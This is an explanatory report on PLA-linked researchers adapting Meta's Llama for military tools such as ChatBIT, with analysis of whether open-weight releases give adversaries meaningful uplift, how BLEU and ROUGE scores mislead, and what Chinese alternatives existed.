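# Does the Chinese military's use of Meta's Llama show that open-weight AI models arm adversaries?

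## What is the dispute about, and what would count as military uplift?

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, develops Llama, a family of AI language models, which are programs that answer questions and write text. OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models on their own servers, but Meta has let outsiders download Llama and run it on their own computers. On 1 November 2024, a news agency and a Washington research institute each reported that researchers at institutes of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had done so.

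In the Reuters report *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, Pomfret and Pang (2024) described a Chinese paper that they dated to June 2024. Its six authors had turned a version of Llama into a chatbot for military questions, which they named ChatBIT. They wanted it to gather and process intelligence and give officers reliable information for operational decisions, and they wrote of later extending it to strategic planning, simulation training and command.

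The research institute was the Jamestown Foundation, where Sunny Cheung studies China's emerging technologies. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) covers the same chatbot and also describes work on Llama by two state arms makers and by Chinese police researchers. Cheung concluded that these adaptations "are improving the country's national defense capabilities", and told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to exploit open models.

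Meta answered the same day. Molly Montgomery, its director of public policy, told Reuters that any use by the PLA was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A spokesperson added that the alleged role of "a single, and outdated, version" of an American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States. Gizmodo's *Open Source Bites Back as China's Military Makes Full Use of Meta* includes a fuller statement, in which Meta also claimed that Chinese companies were releasing their own open models at least as fast as American ones, and that America had to embrace open innovation or risk losing its lead.

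Meta made several defences there, and they don't all answer the same charge. Separating them requires a few definitions.

### Weights, base models and the PLA's research bodies

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations. The numbers in those calculations are the model's weights. Developers set these weights, which determine how the model behaves, by training the model on an enormous amount of text, as the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) explained in a July 2024 report on open models. (NTIA is the part of the US Commerce Department that advises the president on communications policy.) Anyone with the weights can run the model and alter it.

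With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights and customers use the model through an app or a paid interface, so the developer can monitor their requests and cut them off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. Journalists and companies often call these models "open source", but that term normally implies published training code and few limits on use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science with over 100 contributing experts, therefore classes Llama as open-weight.

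A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights. It can ask hosting sites to remove the files, but copies that others have already downloaded remain. Weights released only to a restricted group can also spread beyond the developer's control. In February 2023 Meta offered its first version, LLaMA 1, to approved researchers only, and by March the weights were circulating on the open internet. Llama 2 followed in July 2023 under a broad licence. Reuters named Llama 2 as ChatBIT's starting point, but Cheung's description mixes features of LLaMA 1 and Llama 2.

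A base model is a general model that someone can turn into a specialised one, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of specialised examples. Training the base model accounts for most of the expense. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) put the computing for the whole Llama 2 family at 3.3 million processor hours, which would have cost about $6 million at February 2024 rental prices. The ChatBIT team added about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Someone who downloads an open-weight model pays only to adapt it.

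The PLA answers to the Chinese Communist Party, and its leading research body is the Academy of Military Science. Two of the academy's institutes, the Military Science Information Research Center and the National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology, had authors on the ChatBIT paper, which describes the adaptation of Llama. Other authors came from the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. It is fair to call this group "PLA-linked", meaning that its members belong to PLA bodies, work for them or publish with them. The label does not mean that soldiers use what the group builds. Reuters could not establish whether ChatBIT had entered service, and China's defence ministry did not reply to its questions.

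Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbade using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", but Meta had no practical way to enforce this once someone had downloaded the weights.

### The argument and the replies to it

Neither Reuters nor Cheung set out a formal argument, but one is implicit in Cheung's article and in much of the alarm that followed. It goes roughly like this:

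1. PLA-linked researchers built a military tool on Llama.
2. The tool was useful to the PLA.
3. The PLA could not have had an equally useful tool from another source.
4. Had Meta kept the weights closed, the PLA would have gone without Llama's abilities.
5. So publishing a model's weights arms adversaries.

Premises 3 and 4 are easy to confuse. Premise 3 is about substitutes for Llama, above all Chinese models, while Premise 4 is about whether keeping the weights closed would have kept the model from the Chinese military, given that people can copy or steal closed models.

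Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Meta used the word "alleged" but went little further towards a denial. Its complaint that the use was unauthorised concerns who is to blame and doesn't contradict any of the four premises. If anything, the complaint helps the other side, since Cheung argued that such licence terms are "paper tigers", and a company protesting that someone has broken its rules is a fair example.

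Premise 2 drew more criticism. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 dialogue records "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens (fragments of words) on which developers train most models, and wondered what the team had really achieved. The comparison is not quite fair, because a fine-tuning set is nearly always tiny next to the text used to train the base model, and ChatBIT inherited whatever Llama had learned from that text. Her doubt about new capabilities can still be justified without it. Meyer (2024) gave better grounds for scepticism in the Fortune article *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI*: the version of Llama in question was far from the cutting edge, nobody had explained what "capable" meant in the claims about ChatBIT's performance, and it was unclear whether anyone was using it. Meta also called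 the version "outdated". Cheung, however, considered the team's demonstrations a success.

Meta's remark that Chinese companies release open models as fast as American ones counts against premise 3. If true, it matters a good deal, but so do the models' release dates. A model that a Chinese company published in the autumn of 2024 was no use to researchers who had chosen their base model months earlier. The trillion dollars is even weaker evidence, because it shows how hard China is trying but little about which models a PLA laboratory could download when it started work.

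William Hannas, lead analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, disputed premise 4. He told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because the two countries' best scientists work together too closely. Other critics of the argument point to theft and to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the same abilities.

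The four premises, even if true, concern one fairly small model and a few research institutes, but the conclusion is about open release in general. To reach it, one has to assume that later, stronger releases would help in the same way. Sceptics have a similar problem, because showing that ChatBIT was feeble would not show that a tool built on a far better model would be feeble too.

Some people accept the conclusion, or at least don't dispute it, but deny that much follows from it. The title of the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Military Is Using Meta's AI. So What?* (2024) expresses this attitude. Meta argues similarly when it warns about America losing its lead. Open release might help an adversary somewhat and still be the better policy if closing the models would hurt the United States more.

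### Measuring uplift

The argument as it stands treats its premises as true or false, when most of the disagreement is about how much. "Useful" comes in degrees, and so does "equally useful". A single quantity can take the place of premises 2 to 4. Uplift is what a military can do with a released model beyond what it could do with the best option it would otherwise have had:

*uplift = capability with the release − capability with the best remaining option*

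The PLA's remaining options are a Chinese model, a model it trains itself, a distilled copy of an American model, or a stolen one. The formula uses the best of these options because a competent military would choose it.

In a hypothetical test of intelligence analysis scored out of 100, analysts score 60 with a chatbot built on Llama, 57 with one built on the best Chinese model, and 20 with no language model. The uplift from Llama is the 3-point gain over the Chinese model. Readers who are told only what a chatbot can do may instead count the 40-point gain over having no model. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, discusses ChatBIT's possible effects on Asian security at some length but does not cover what else the PLA might have used.

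The uplift also depends on the score of the Chinese alternative. If the Llama chatbot scores 60 and the Chinese one scores 62, the uplift is zero, even though the researchers did build on Llama. If the Chinese one scores 35, the uplift is 25 and the alarm looks justified. So a demonstration of ChatBIT can't establish the uplift, however well or badly ChatBIT performs. Neither can a comparison with another model derived from Llama. Cheung reports that ChatBIT beat a chatbot called Vicuna-13B, but Vicuna is itself built on Llama. We may learn something about the team's fine-tuning from that result, but not what the team would have had without Llama.

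The choice of Llama is some evidence that it was the best model available, since researchers with access to a clearly better Chinese base model would probably have used it. But people also choose a model because it is well documented or because their colleagues already know it, and a gap of 3 points, or no gap, is consistent with choosing Llama for those reasons.

A score also doesn't show how much time the release saves. Suppose the Chinese model scores 57 today and will reach 60 in five months. The release has then saved the PLA five months of development, which is a second way to measure the uplift. The same three-point gap could take two weeks to close, or two years if the last few points are the hardest to gain. The value of five months depends on the army's situation. An army that needs three years to bring any software into service may barely notice, but in a crisis five months could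 be all the time available.

Uplift is more naturally measured in months when the alternative is a model that someone still has to build. By Kapoor and colleagues' cost figures, a national military could easily afford the computing used to train Llama 2, so the money saved is not much of an uplift. The PLA might instead have lacked people who know how to train such a model, or enough good chips, and the time to make up for either shortage. A laboratory that starts early on a borrowed model also learns how to collect military data and test the results. It can probably apply most of that knowledge to a different base model later, so some of the benefit would outlast Llama's advantage.

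Others already measure gaps in AI capability by time. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* advised the government to track the lag between a capability's appearance in leading closed models and its arrival in open ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats the same lag in hacking ability as preparation time for defenders. Both compare open models with closed ones. Uplift for the PLA depends instead on the gap between an American open model and the best alternative available to the PLA, and either gap can change without the other.

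Scores on question-answering tests don't measure military power. Better summaries of foreign news might improve a commander's decisions, or they might go unread. Even a correct uplift figure for a task is therefore only a first step towards a claim about armed strength. To conclude from it that open-weight models "arm" adversaries is to assume that doing the task better makes a military stronger.

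### Where the comparison comes from

This way of thinking predates the ChatBIT story. In December 2023, Rishi Bommasani, Sayash Kapoor and several co-authors published a policy brief which, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), urged people to judge open models by their marginal risk relative to closed models or existing technologies. Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into a method, defining marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk from deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. Military uplift applies the same comparison to a military's use of open models. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that researchers who test for marginal risk often call their experiments "uplift studies".

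The method has six steps. Kapoor and colleagues did not apply it to ChatBIT, which became news months later, but what each step would require is fairly easy to see.

| Step | What it would require in the ChatBIT case |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Who in the PLA would use the tool, for what task, and with what resources |
| Existing risk without open models | How well PLA analysts already do that task with search engines, older software and their own staff |
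| Existing defences | What already limits the damage, such as secrecy about US forces |
| Evidence of marginal risk | How much better a tool built on Llama performs than one built on the next-best base |
| Ease of defending against the new risk | Whether the United States and its allies could adapt, perhaps with the same models |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | What outsiders cannot see, including whether anyone uses the tool |

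Cheung's article covers the first row well but offers little on the fourth. Kapoor and colleagues found similar gaps when they reviewed seven studies of misuse, one for each type of harm they surveyed. The analysis was incomplete in six. They cautioned that an incomplete study may still be right about the danger, but it has not shown that open models made the danger worse.

The method does not always support release. Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two cases. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers had long had other tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but once someone shares a suitably fine-tuned open model, people with no skill can produce them, and no one can withdraw the models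 already in circulation.

None of their seven harms was a foreign army's use of a model, so carrying the method over to the PLA is an extension, and a state differs from a swindler in ways that matter here. It has more alternatives, which should lower the uplift from any given release. It can also do more with what it gets. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so that the risk from those models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. A national military is about as well-resourced as actors get. (Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, and it too weighs openness against marginal risk, so the idea is no longer peculiar to one side of the Pacific.)

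A company with models to release benefits from the marginal-risk test, because the test subtracts whatever is already available. Meta asked NTIA to use it when the agency was preparing its report, and Pineau, who played down ChatBIT's training data, co-wrote the Kapoor paper with 24 others. But Microsoft and a number of civil-society groups also asked for the test. Its logic doesn't depend on who recommends it, though the choice of what to subtract deserves suspicion.

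### What the comparison leaves out

NTIA's definition of marginal risk shows the difficulty. It counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from closed weights, from other technologies or lesser models, and from open models already in circulation. The last comparison is sensible for an agency deciding about future releases, because it cannot undo the old ones. It also means that each release raises the level of risk that the next must exceed to count as marginal.

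Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best Chinese model stays at 57 while American companies release ten models in succession, the first scoring 60 and each later one 3 points higher than the last. Each release gives the PLA an uplift of 3 over what was available the day before, so a regulator who tolerates an uplift of 3 would allow all ten. By the end the PLA has a model that scores 87, 30 points above anything it could have had from Chinese developers. The 2025 safety report calls this the "boiling frog" problem, and its 2026 successor repeats the warning that small increases can add up to a large one. The obvious safeguard is to also measure uplift from a fixed starting point.

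Whether keeping the weights closed would have made a difference also depends on whether the question is about Meta's decision alone or a policy for every American developer, and people on both sides of the dispute conflate the two. Suppose two American companies each publish a model that scores 60, while the best Chinese model scores 40. If only one company had withheld its model, the PLA would have used the other's, so each can truthfully say that its own release gave no uplift. Yet the two releases together raised the score of the best model available to the PLA by 20 points.

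The problem is worse when the baseline includes rivals' future models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if each company counts what it expects competitors to release, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. Meta's statement that Chinese companies are releasing models just as fast contains some of this reasoning. It may be accurate, but a Chinese company could say the same about Meta. NTIA warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) found that developers still had no shared baseline two years after the Kapoor paper.

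Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, account for the harm of withholding it, or address risks that nobody has foreseen. In the military case, the missing benefits include military ones. Meyer reported that three days after the Reuters story, Meta announced it was making Llama available for US national security work, with partners including Lockheed Martin and Palantir. If a release helps the US armed forces as much as it helps the PLA, the PLA has gained real uplift, but the balance between the two may not have changed.

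## What did Chinese military researchers build with Llama, and how well did it work?

*Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presented ChatBIT as an aid to open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news sites and social media. The seven-page paper appeared in *National Defense Technology*, a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. Four of the six authors came from the two civilian universities, and the grant they acknowledged came from Beijing's municipal science foundation.

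Language models hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements as fluently as true ones, and the team considered existing models too unreliable for direct use on military intelligence. To address this, they fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, on the roughly 100,000 dialogue records they had collected from the internet. They then put questions about military knowledge to ChatBIT and Vicuna-13B and scored the answers.

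Cheung, citing the paper, describes the fine-tuning method as low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. If *W* is one of the model's tables of weights, the adapted model uses *W + BA*, where *B* is a tall, narrow table and *A* is a short, wide one. A typical table in LLaMA-13B has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, or about 26 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, a common choice, together they contain about 82,000 numbers, or 0.3% as many, which a university department can afford to train.

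A dataset smaller than the 100,000 records Joelle Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" can clearly change how a model answers. *Vicuna* (2023), the announcement by LMSYS, the group of American and Emirati university researchers who made the model, reports that they used only about 70,000 conversations. Training took eight processors one day and cost around $300. Yet GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, rated Vicuna's answers above plain LLaMA's on more than 90% of the test questions. A small dataset is much less likely to make a 13-billion-weight model good at reasoning, and LMSYS admitted that Vicuna was still poor at reasoning and mathematics and could get its facts wrong.

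### What BLEU and ROUGE measure

ChatBIT beat Vicuna on all four measures Zhang and colleagues used, by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. They concluded that ChatBIT gives "more accurate and reliable information" on military questions. The scores support that conclusion only if they measure accuracy and reliability.

Researchers devised BLEU for machine translation and ROUGE for summaries. For both, a program compares the model's answer to each question with a reference answer and scores how much of the wording matches, usually from 0 to 100.

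ROUGE-1, in its basic form, is the percentage of the reference's words that also occur in the model's answer. ROUGE-2 is the same percentage for pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L is the length of the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, even with other words in between, divided by the length of the reference. Many versions also calculate the percentage of the model's answer that matches the reference and combine the two percentages.

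BLEU starts from the model's answer and takes a few more steps:

1. Find the share of the answer's single words that occur in the reference. Call it *p₁*. A word earns credit no more often than it occurs in the reference, so an answer can't score well by repeating "missile" twenty times.
2. Do the same for runs of two, three and four words, which gives *p₂*, *p₃* and *p₄*.
3. Multiply the four shares together and take the fourth root.
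4. If the answer is shorter than the reference, multiply the result by a brevity penalty, *e^(1 − r/c)*, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the answer. Otherwise the penalty is 1.

In one line:

*BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)*

None of these steps involves checking a fact. Suppose an analyst asks about an imaginary missile, and the reference answer is "The missile has a range of 300 kilometres and entered service in 2015." One chatbot answers, "The missile has a range of 900 kilometres and entered service in 2015." The answer is badly wrong, but 12 of its 13 words match, as do 10 of its 12 word pairs, 8 of its 11 runs of three words and 6 of its 10 runs of four. The brevity penalty is 1 because the two texts are equally long, so the score is the fourth root of the product of those four fractions, or 0.761.

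A second chatbot answers, "Soldiers first received it in 2015, and it can hit targets 300 km away." This is correct, but it shares only four words with the reference answer ("in", "2015", "and" and "300") and no sequence of three consecutive words.

| Measure | False answer (900 kilometres) | True answer in other words |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 92.3 | 30.8 |
| ROUGE-2 | 83.3 | 8.3 |
| ROUGE-L | 92.3 | 15.4 |
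| BLEU | 76.1 | 0 |

This is an extreme case. Over many questions, a chatbot that knows the subject will tend to share more words with the reference answers than one that doesn't, so the scores have some value. But the ChatBIT team wanted to reduce hallucinations, which are often fluent answers with one wrong number, and the four measures are badly suited to detecting those.

### How much better than Vicuna?

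The gains look small, though they are hard to judge because the abstract includes only the differences between the two models' scores. A rise of 2.39 points would be an improvement of almost 50% from a score of 5, but about 6% from a score of 40. The abstract also doesn't include a margin of error or the number of test questions.

ChatBIT could have gained a few points without any gain in military knowledge. If the test questions came from the same collection as the training dialogues, ChatBIT, unlike Vicuna, had been trained on answers worded much like the reference answers. Cheung also reports that Chinese researchers found Llama had too little Chinese-language data. If the questions were in Chinese, as they probably were, training on 100,000 Chinese dialogues would have given ChatBIT an advantage over Vicuna on almost any subject. A lead of two or three points is small given that advantage,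 though some of it could in principle reflect real knowledge.

Vicuna was also a weak baseline. By 2024 it was an old and small model, and its makers had warned about its factual accuracy. The reported comparison includes no chatbot built on a Chinese base model, even though such a base was a practical choice, and the Armed Police project in Cui (2024), *艾武大模型+*, used one. It includes no frontier model either, so there is no way to tell how far ChatBIT was behind the best systems of the day. Intelligence officers did not grade the answers for errors. The team also did not test whether ChatBIT helped with real work, such as whether analysts using it wrote a better report on a foreign exercise, or wrote it faster, than analysts using a search engine.

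Cheung describes two sample answers from the paper that are the best evidence in ChatBIT's favour. Asked about the United States Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT accurately described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna's answer was wrong. Asked how a weapon's "combat power contribution rate" relates to combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave a detailed analysis and Vicuna a superficial one. Cheung considered ChatBIT "a powerful model" and reported that its makers thought it was ready for military question-answering, situational analysis and operational support.

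These examples are better evidence than the scores of whether ChatBIT answered correctly. But there are only two, and researchers tend to publish favorable examples. The first also concerns a public body whose work anyone can look up. Such evidence is weak support for Cheung's reading. It supports a narrower claim, that a cheap round of fine-tuning made an old model somewhat better at discussing military subjects.

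### Where the 90% figure came from

Some press coverage reported a much more impressive result. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* said in its headline and text that ChatBIT performed at around 90% of GPT-4's level, which would have been startling for a model of this size. The figure almost certainly comes from Vicuna, and even Vicuna's figure was not a comparison with GPT-4.

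LMSYS released Vicuna in March 2023 and advertised it as having 90% of ChatGPT's quality, with an asterisked note that the figure came from a "fun and non-scientific evaluation". The team wrote 80 questions with GPT-4's help, in eight categories that included role-play, estimation puzzles, coding and mathematics. They collected answers from five chatbots, then had GPT-4 compare Vicuna's answers with each rival's in pairs and mark each answer out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 in total and ChatGPT 693, which put Vicuna at 92% of ChatGPT's score. GPT-4 judged the answers but did not compete, and ChatGPT ran by default on an older, weaker model.

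The marks were also rather unstable. Vicuna's total was 638 when GPT-4 graded its answers alongside ChatGPT's, 655.5 alongside Google Bard's, and 704 alongside those of Alpaca, an earlier chatbot built on LLaMA. Changing the rival alone could apparently move Vicuna's total by 66 points, more than the 55 that separated it from ChatGPT. LMSYS called the method "not yet a rigorous approach" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics.

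By November 2024 the claim had changed. Cheung wrote that Vicuna had "allegedly" reached roughly 90% of GPT-4's performance, though GPT-4 had been the judge in the original comparison, not the model Vicuna was compared with. Pomfret and Pang reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. Tom's Hardware applied the 90% figure to ChatBIT itself.

The claim is still unsupported once the competitor's name is corrected. ChatBIT's win over Vicuna, which was rated at 92% of ChatGPT's quality, doesn't show that ChatBIT would reach at least 92%, because the two results come from different tests. GPT-4 marked Vicuna's answers to general questions for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, whereas the Chinese team counted matching words in answers about military matters. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject sometimes raises its score on the second kind of test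 while lowering it on the first.

### LLaMA 1 or Llama 2?

ChatBIT was probably built on LLaMA 1, although most news reports named Llama 2. Zhang and colleagues wrote "LLaMA-13B" in both the Chinese and the English abstract, and Meta used that capitalisation for its first model but spelled the second "Llama 2".

The reports that point to Llama 2 confuse it with LLaMA 1. In one version of their article, Pomfret and Pang write that the team used "Llama 2 13B", which they date to February 2023. Meta released LLaMA 1 that month and Llama 2 five months later. GZERO Media's *Meta's AI is being used by Chinese military researchers* repeats the mistake. Another version of Pomfret and Pang's article has "an earlier Llama 13B" instead, which may be a correction. Cheung links the base model to Llama 2, but gives LLaMA 1's training size of one trillion tokens and cites the February 2023 paper in which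 Meta introduced LLaMA 1. Meta trained Llama 2 on about two trillion tokens.

The model's size doesn't show which version was used, because LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 both include a 13-billion-weight model. The choice of Vicuna for comparison doesn't help either, because LMSYS built the original Vicuna on LLaMA 1 but released a version based on Llama 2 in August 2023. The spelling "LLaMA" is good evidence for LLaMA 1, but it isn't conclusive, because researchers often use that spelling for the whole family.

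The answer matters because Meta had offered LLaMA 1 only to approved researchers. On 3 March 2023, about a week after the first applications for access, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. The link led to the entire package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, so it included the 13-billion-weight model.

If ChatBIT was built on LLaMA 1, its makers could have obtained the model in at least two ways. Meta may have approved an application, perhaps from one of the university researchers, or the makers may have used the leaked files or one of the many copies others made from them. The leak was certainly the easier way. If they used it, the best-known example of an adversary exploiting open release began with a model that Meta had tried to restrict.

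If the team used a leaked copy of LLaMA 1, ChatBIT would be weaker evidence against open release, though perhaps by less than it first appears. Meta had sent the weights to approved outsiders, a much looser arrangement than keeping them on its own servers, so the leak is poor evidence about how well a truly closed model can be protected. Even without the leak, the team could have downloaded and fine-tuned a better model of the same size from Llama 2, which Meta released about a year before the paper.

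### Jamming and simulated forces

Cheung found two other studies that involve Llama 2 itself, which makes them clearer examples of military researchers using an openly released model. They come from state arms makers, not the PLA's own institutes.

Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which builds the country's military aircraft, used Llama 2 in an electronic warfare simulation in which an aircraft jams enemy radar to protect itself. According to Cheung, Llama chooses the general settings for the jamming, and a second AI program makes moment-to-moment adjustments as the enemy manoeuvres. The second program learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and gradually chooses the actions that earn more reward more often. With Llama added, reward scores rose by about 25 to 31%.

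A simulated reward is a score under rules that the researchers wrote. The 25% rise means that the combined system scored better in the simulation than the system the researchers compared it with, not that 25% more aircraft would survive. For example, if the rules award 10 points each time the enemy radar loses its target and subtract 1 for each wasted burst of jamming, a system that makes the radar lose its target 13 times and wastes 30 bursts scores 100. A system that does so just as often but wastes only 5 bursts scores 125, which is 25% higher, though it protects the aircraft no better. In AVIC's simulation, according to Cheung, the system both jammed more successfully and wasted fewer actions, but the percentage doesn't show how much each contributed.

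The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If the rules gave every run 100 extra points, the same two systems would score 200 and 225, and the gain would shrink to 12.5% with no change in behaviour. Any result of this kind also depends on how realistic the simulated enemy is. A real radar operator may change frequency or tactics in ways the programmers did not foresee.

Two press reports on what appears to be the same study (the journal, month and company match, but neither report names Llama) make the system sound closer to a weapon. Chen, in *J-20 designer arms electronic warfare drones with generative AI*, reported that it made better air-combat decisions in tests than reinforcement learning or experienced human experts. The Decoder's *Chinese researchers experiment with LLMs to control military drones* adds that it could adapt its attack up to ten times a second and that the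 project was still in testing. The researchers reportedly also trained the language model on classified material, including combat logs and weapons inventories, so part of the improvement may have come from data that Meta never had. Running the same simulation with a Chinese model instead of Llama would have shown how much the results depended on Llama, but neither Cheung nor the press reports mention such a test.

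The other study came from an institute of NORINCO, a large maker of weapons for China's ground forces. Its researchers explored using Llama 2's largest version, with 70 billion weights, to control computer-generated forces, the simulated soldiers and vehicles in training exercises. Older simulations often move these units by fixed scripts, which trainees learn to predict. As Cheung describes the proposal, a language model would interpret the battlefield and produce more varied behaviour, which could make PLA exercises more realistic. Cheung gives no performance figures, and the claimed benefit to training is only a possibility, though a fairly plausible one. A mistake by a simulated tank crew does little harm, so an unreliable model could be useful in training long before it should be trusted with intelligence work.

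### Has anyone put these tools into service?

Cheung describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for policing and electronic warfare in a section heading, but the text below it is more cautious. It covers AVIC's simulation and police applications whose implementation is still under study, for instance in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province. Pomfret and Pang could not tell whether ChatBIT was in service, and in July 2025 RSIS was still writing about its "potential impact" on security.

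*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report for the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, contains the fullest public search for later evidence. Haver searched PLA newspapers, research papers, patent applications, procurement records and contractors' websites, and found that military interest in Llama continued after ChatBIT. In October 2024 the National University of Defense Technology applied for a patent on a system for processing satellite images. The application repeatedly refers to two small Meta models, Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. In December the Military Science Information Research Center applied for a patent on a method of turning English-language websites into short news briefs in Chinese. The first-named inventor was Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors.

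The December application suggests that at least part of the ChatBIT team kept working on the same problem. It lists Llama as one of several options, along with BLOOM (another foreign open model) and three Chinese model families. An application from September 2024 has a longer list that includes closed models such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. Applicants often list many alternatives so that a patent covers as much as possible, so a model's appearance on the list is weak evidence that the inventors used it and no evidence that soldiers did.

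Procurement records are better evidence of use, since they show an organisation trying to buy something. Haver found hundreds of probable references to generative AI in them, mostly from late 2023 onwards. But only three were likely cases of the PLA or the arms industry buying or seeking the technology for intelligence work, and one of those was an early-warning system for infectious disease. Another fifteen were plausible but too vague to confirm. As Haver describes them, none of the three likely cases specifies Llama.

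The closest link between Llama and a product for the armed forces may be Tianji, a "military large model" sold by a contractor called DataExa, which reportedly counts PLA regional commands among its customers. In October 2023 DataExa announced that it had built Tianji on a platform that included Llama, BLOOM and ChatGLM, a Chinese model. But Haver noticed that in a promotional video a month later, Tianji's intelligence chatbot appeared to run on ChatGLM. Llama may have contributed to another part of Tianji, but the public record doesn't show whether it did.

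A secret system might leave no public trace, so the lack of evidence for a Llama-based tool in service is a weaker sign that none exists than it would be for an ordinary government department. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, which also draws on PLA procurement notices, warns that such data offers limited visibility. Still, the same kinds of records do contain signs that the military uses other models. By late May 2025, Haver had counted more than 150 references in the procurement documents to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, though some were duplicates. Another contractor, TRS, claimed to have supplied military customers with an intelligence tool built on a DeepSeek model. Haver cautions that sellers have reason to exaggerate, and that it is unclear how extensively the PLA will use generative AI in its intelligence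 work or how well it will perform.

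## Could they have used Chinese models instead?

At least one group of Chinese military researchers tried Llama alongside Chinese models and chose a Chinese one. The group works at the Engineering University of the People's Armed Police in Xi'an. The Armed Police is an internal security force, separate from the PLA but under the same Central Military Commission. The group's paper, *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024), describes a "virtual staff officer" for commanders and explains how the group chose its language model. It came out in May 2024, a month before the ChatBIT paper.

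A commander gives Aiwu a spoken order, which speech-recognition software turns into text. The language model picks out the task, the units and the places, and a person confirms them. Smaller programs then look up nearby forces and plan routes, and the language model writes up the results as a plan. In the published demonstration, the order concerned an earthquake, and Aiwu had to find rescue units and draft their march plan. The base model's two main jobs were therefore to extract "entities", such as names and places, and to draft reports.

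Military networks are cut off from the internet, so the group wanted a model it could run on its own machines. To imitate such a network, it ran the models on two V100S graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, a modest set-up even for a university. It tested LLaMA-7B and two small Chinese models, GLM-6B (better known as ChatGLM-6B) and its successor GLM3-6B, both from Tsinghua University and the Beijing company Zhipu AI. For comparison, it tried three larger Chinese models over the internet.

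| Model | Where it ran | Weights (billions) | Extracting entities | Drafting a plan | Explaining its results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B (Meta) | Own cards | 7 | Usable | Usable for reference, weaker in Chinese | Poor |
| GLM-6B (Zhipu) | Own cards | 6 | Usable | Usable for reference | Poor |
| GLM3-6B (Zhipu) | Own cards | 6 | Usable | Usable for reference | Poor |
| Ernie 3.5 (Baidu) | Online | 20 | Usable | Usable for reference | Poor |
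| GLM-3 (Zhipu) | Online | 130 | Usable | Usable for reference | Poor |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu) | Online | 130 | Usable | Usable for reference | Fairly strong |

LLaMA-7B and the small Chinese models received the same ratings on both jobs, except for the remark about Llama's Chinese. Cui and colleagues noted that even Llama 2's larger training set contained little Chinese, and called the Llama family a typical example of technology outside China's control. GLM-6B's makers had trained it on Chinese and English, and a compressed version needed only 7 gigabytes of memory to fine-tune. The group chose GLM-6B and later moved to GLM3-6B. The group admitted that GLM-6B had a weak memory and was easy to mislead, and made up for this with outside databases and the smaller programs.

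With the online models, direct questions about military matters could trigger the provider's content filter, and the same question often got different answers. The group had good reason to want downloadable weights, but it didn't need American ones.

This evidence is useful but not very precise. The paper rates the models in words, without giving scores or the number of test questions, so a rating of "usable" could cover a large difference in quality. The local models also had about half as many weights as the one behind ChatBIT. Cui and colleagues had found a Chinese model that was good enough for their purpose, but they didn't claim it was the best in the world, and they wrote that Chinese models still performed well below foreign ones.

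They had probably found it quite early. A survey by the same group, *Review of Military Applications of Foundation Model Technology* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2024), reports that Aiwu won a competition for defence uses of language models in August 2023. Neither paper names the model in the winning entry, but GLM3-6B did not come out until that October, so their earlier choice, GLM-6B, most likely dates from before then.

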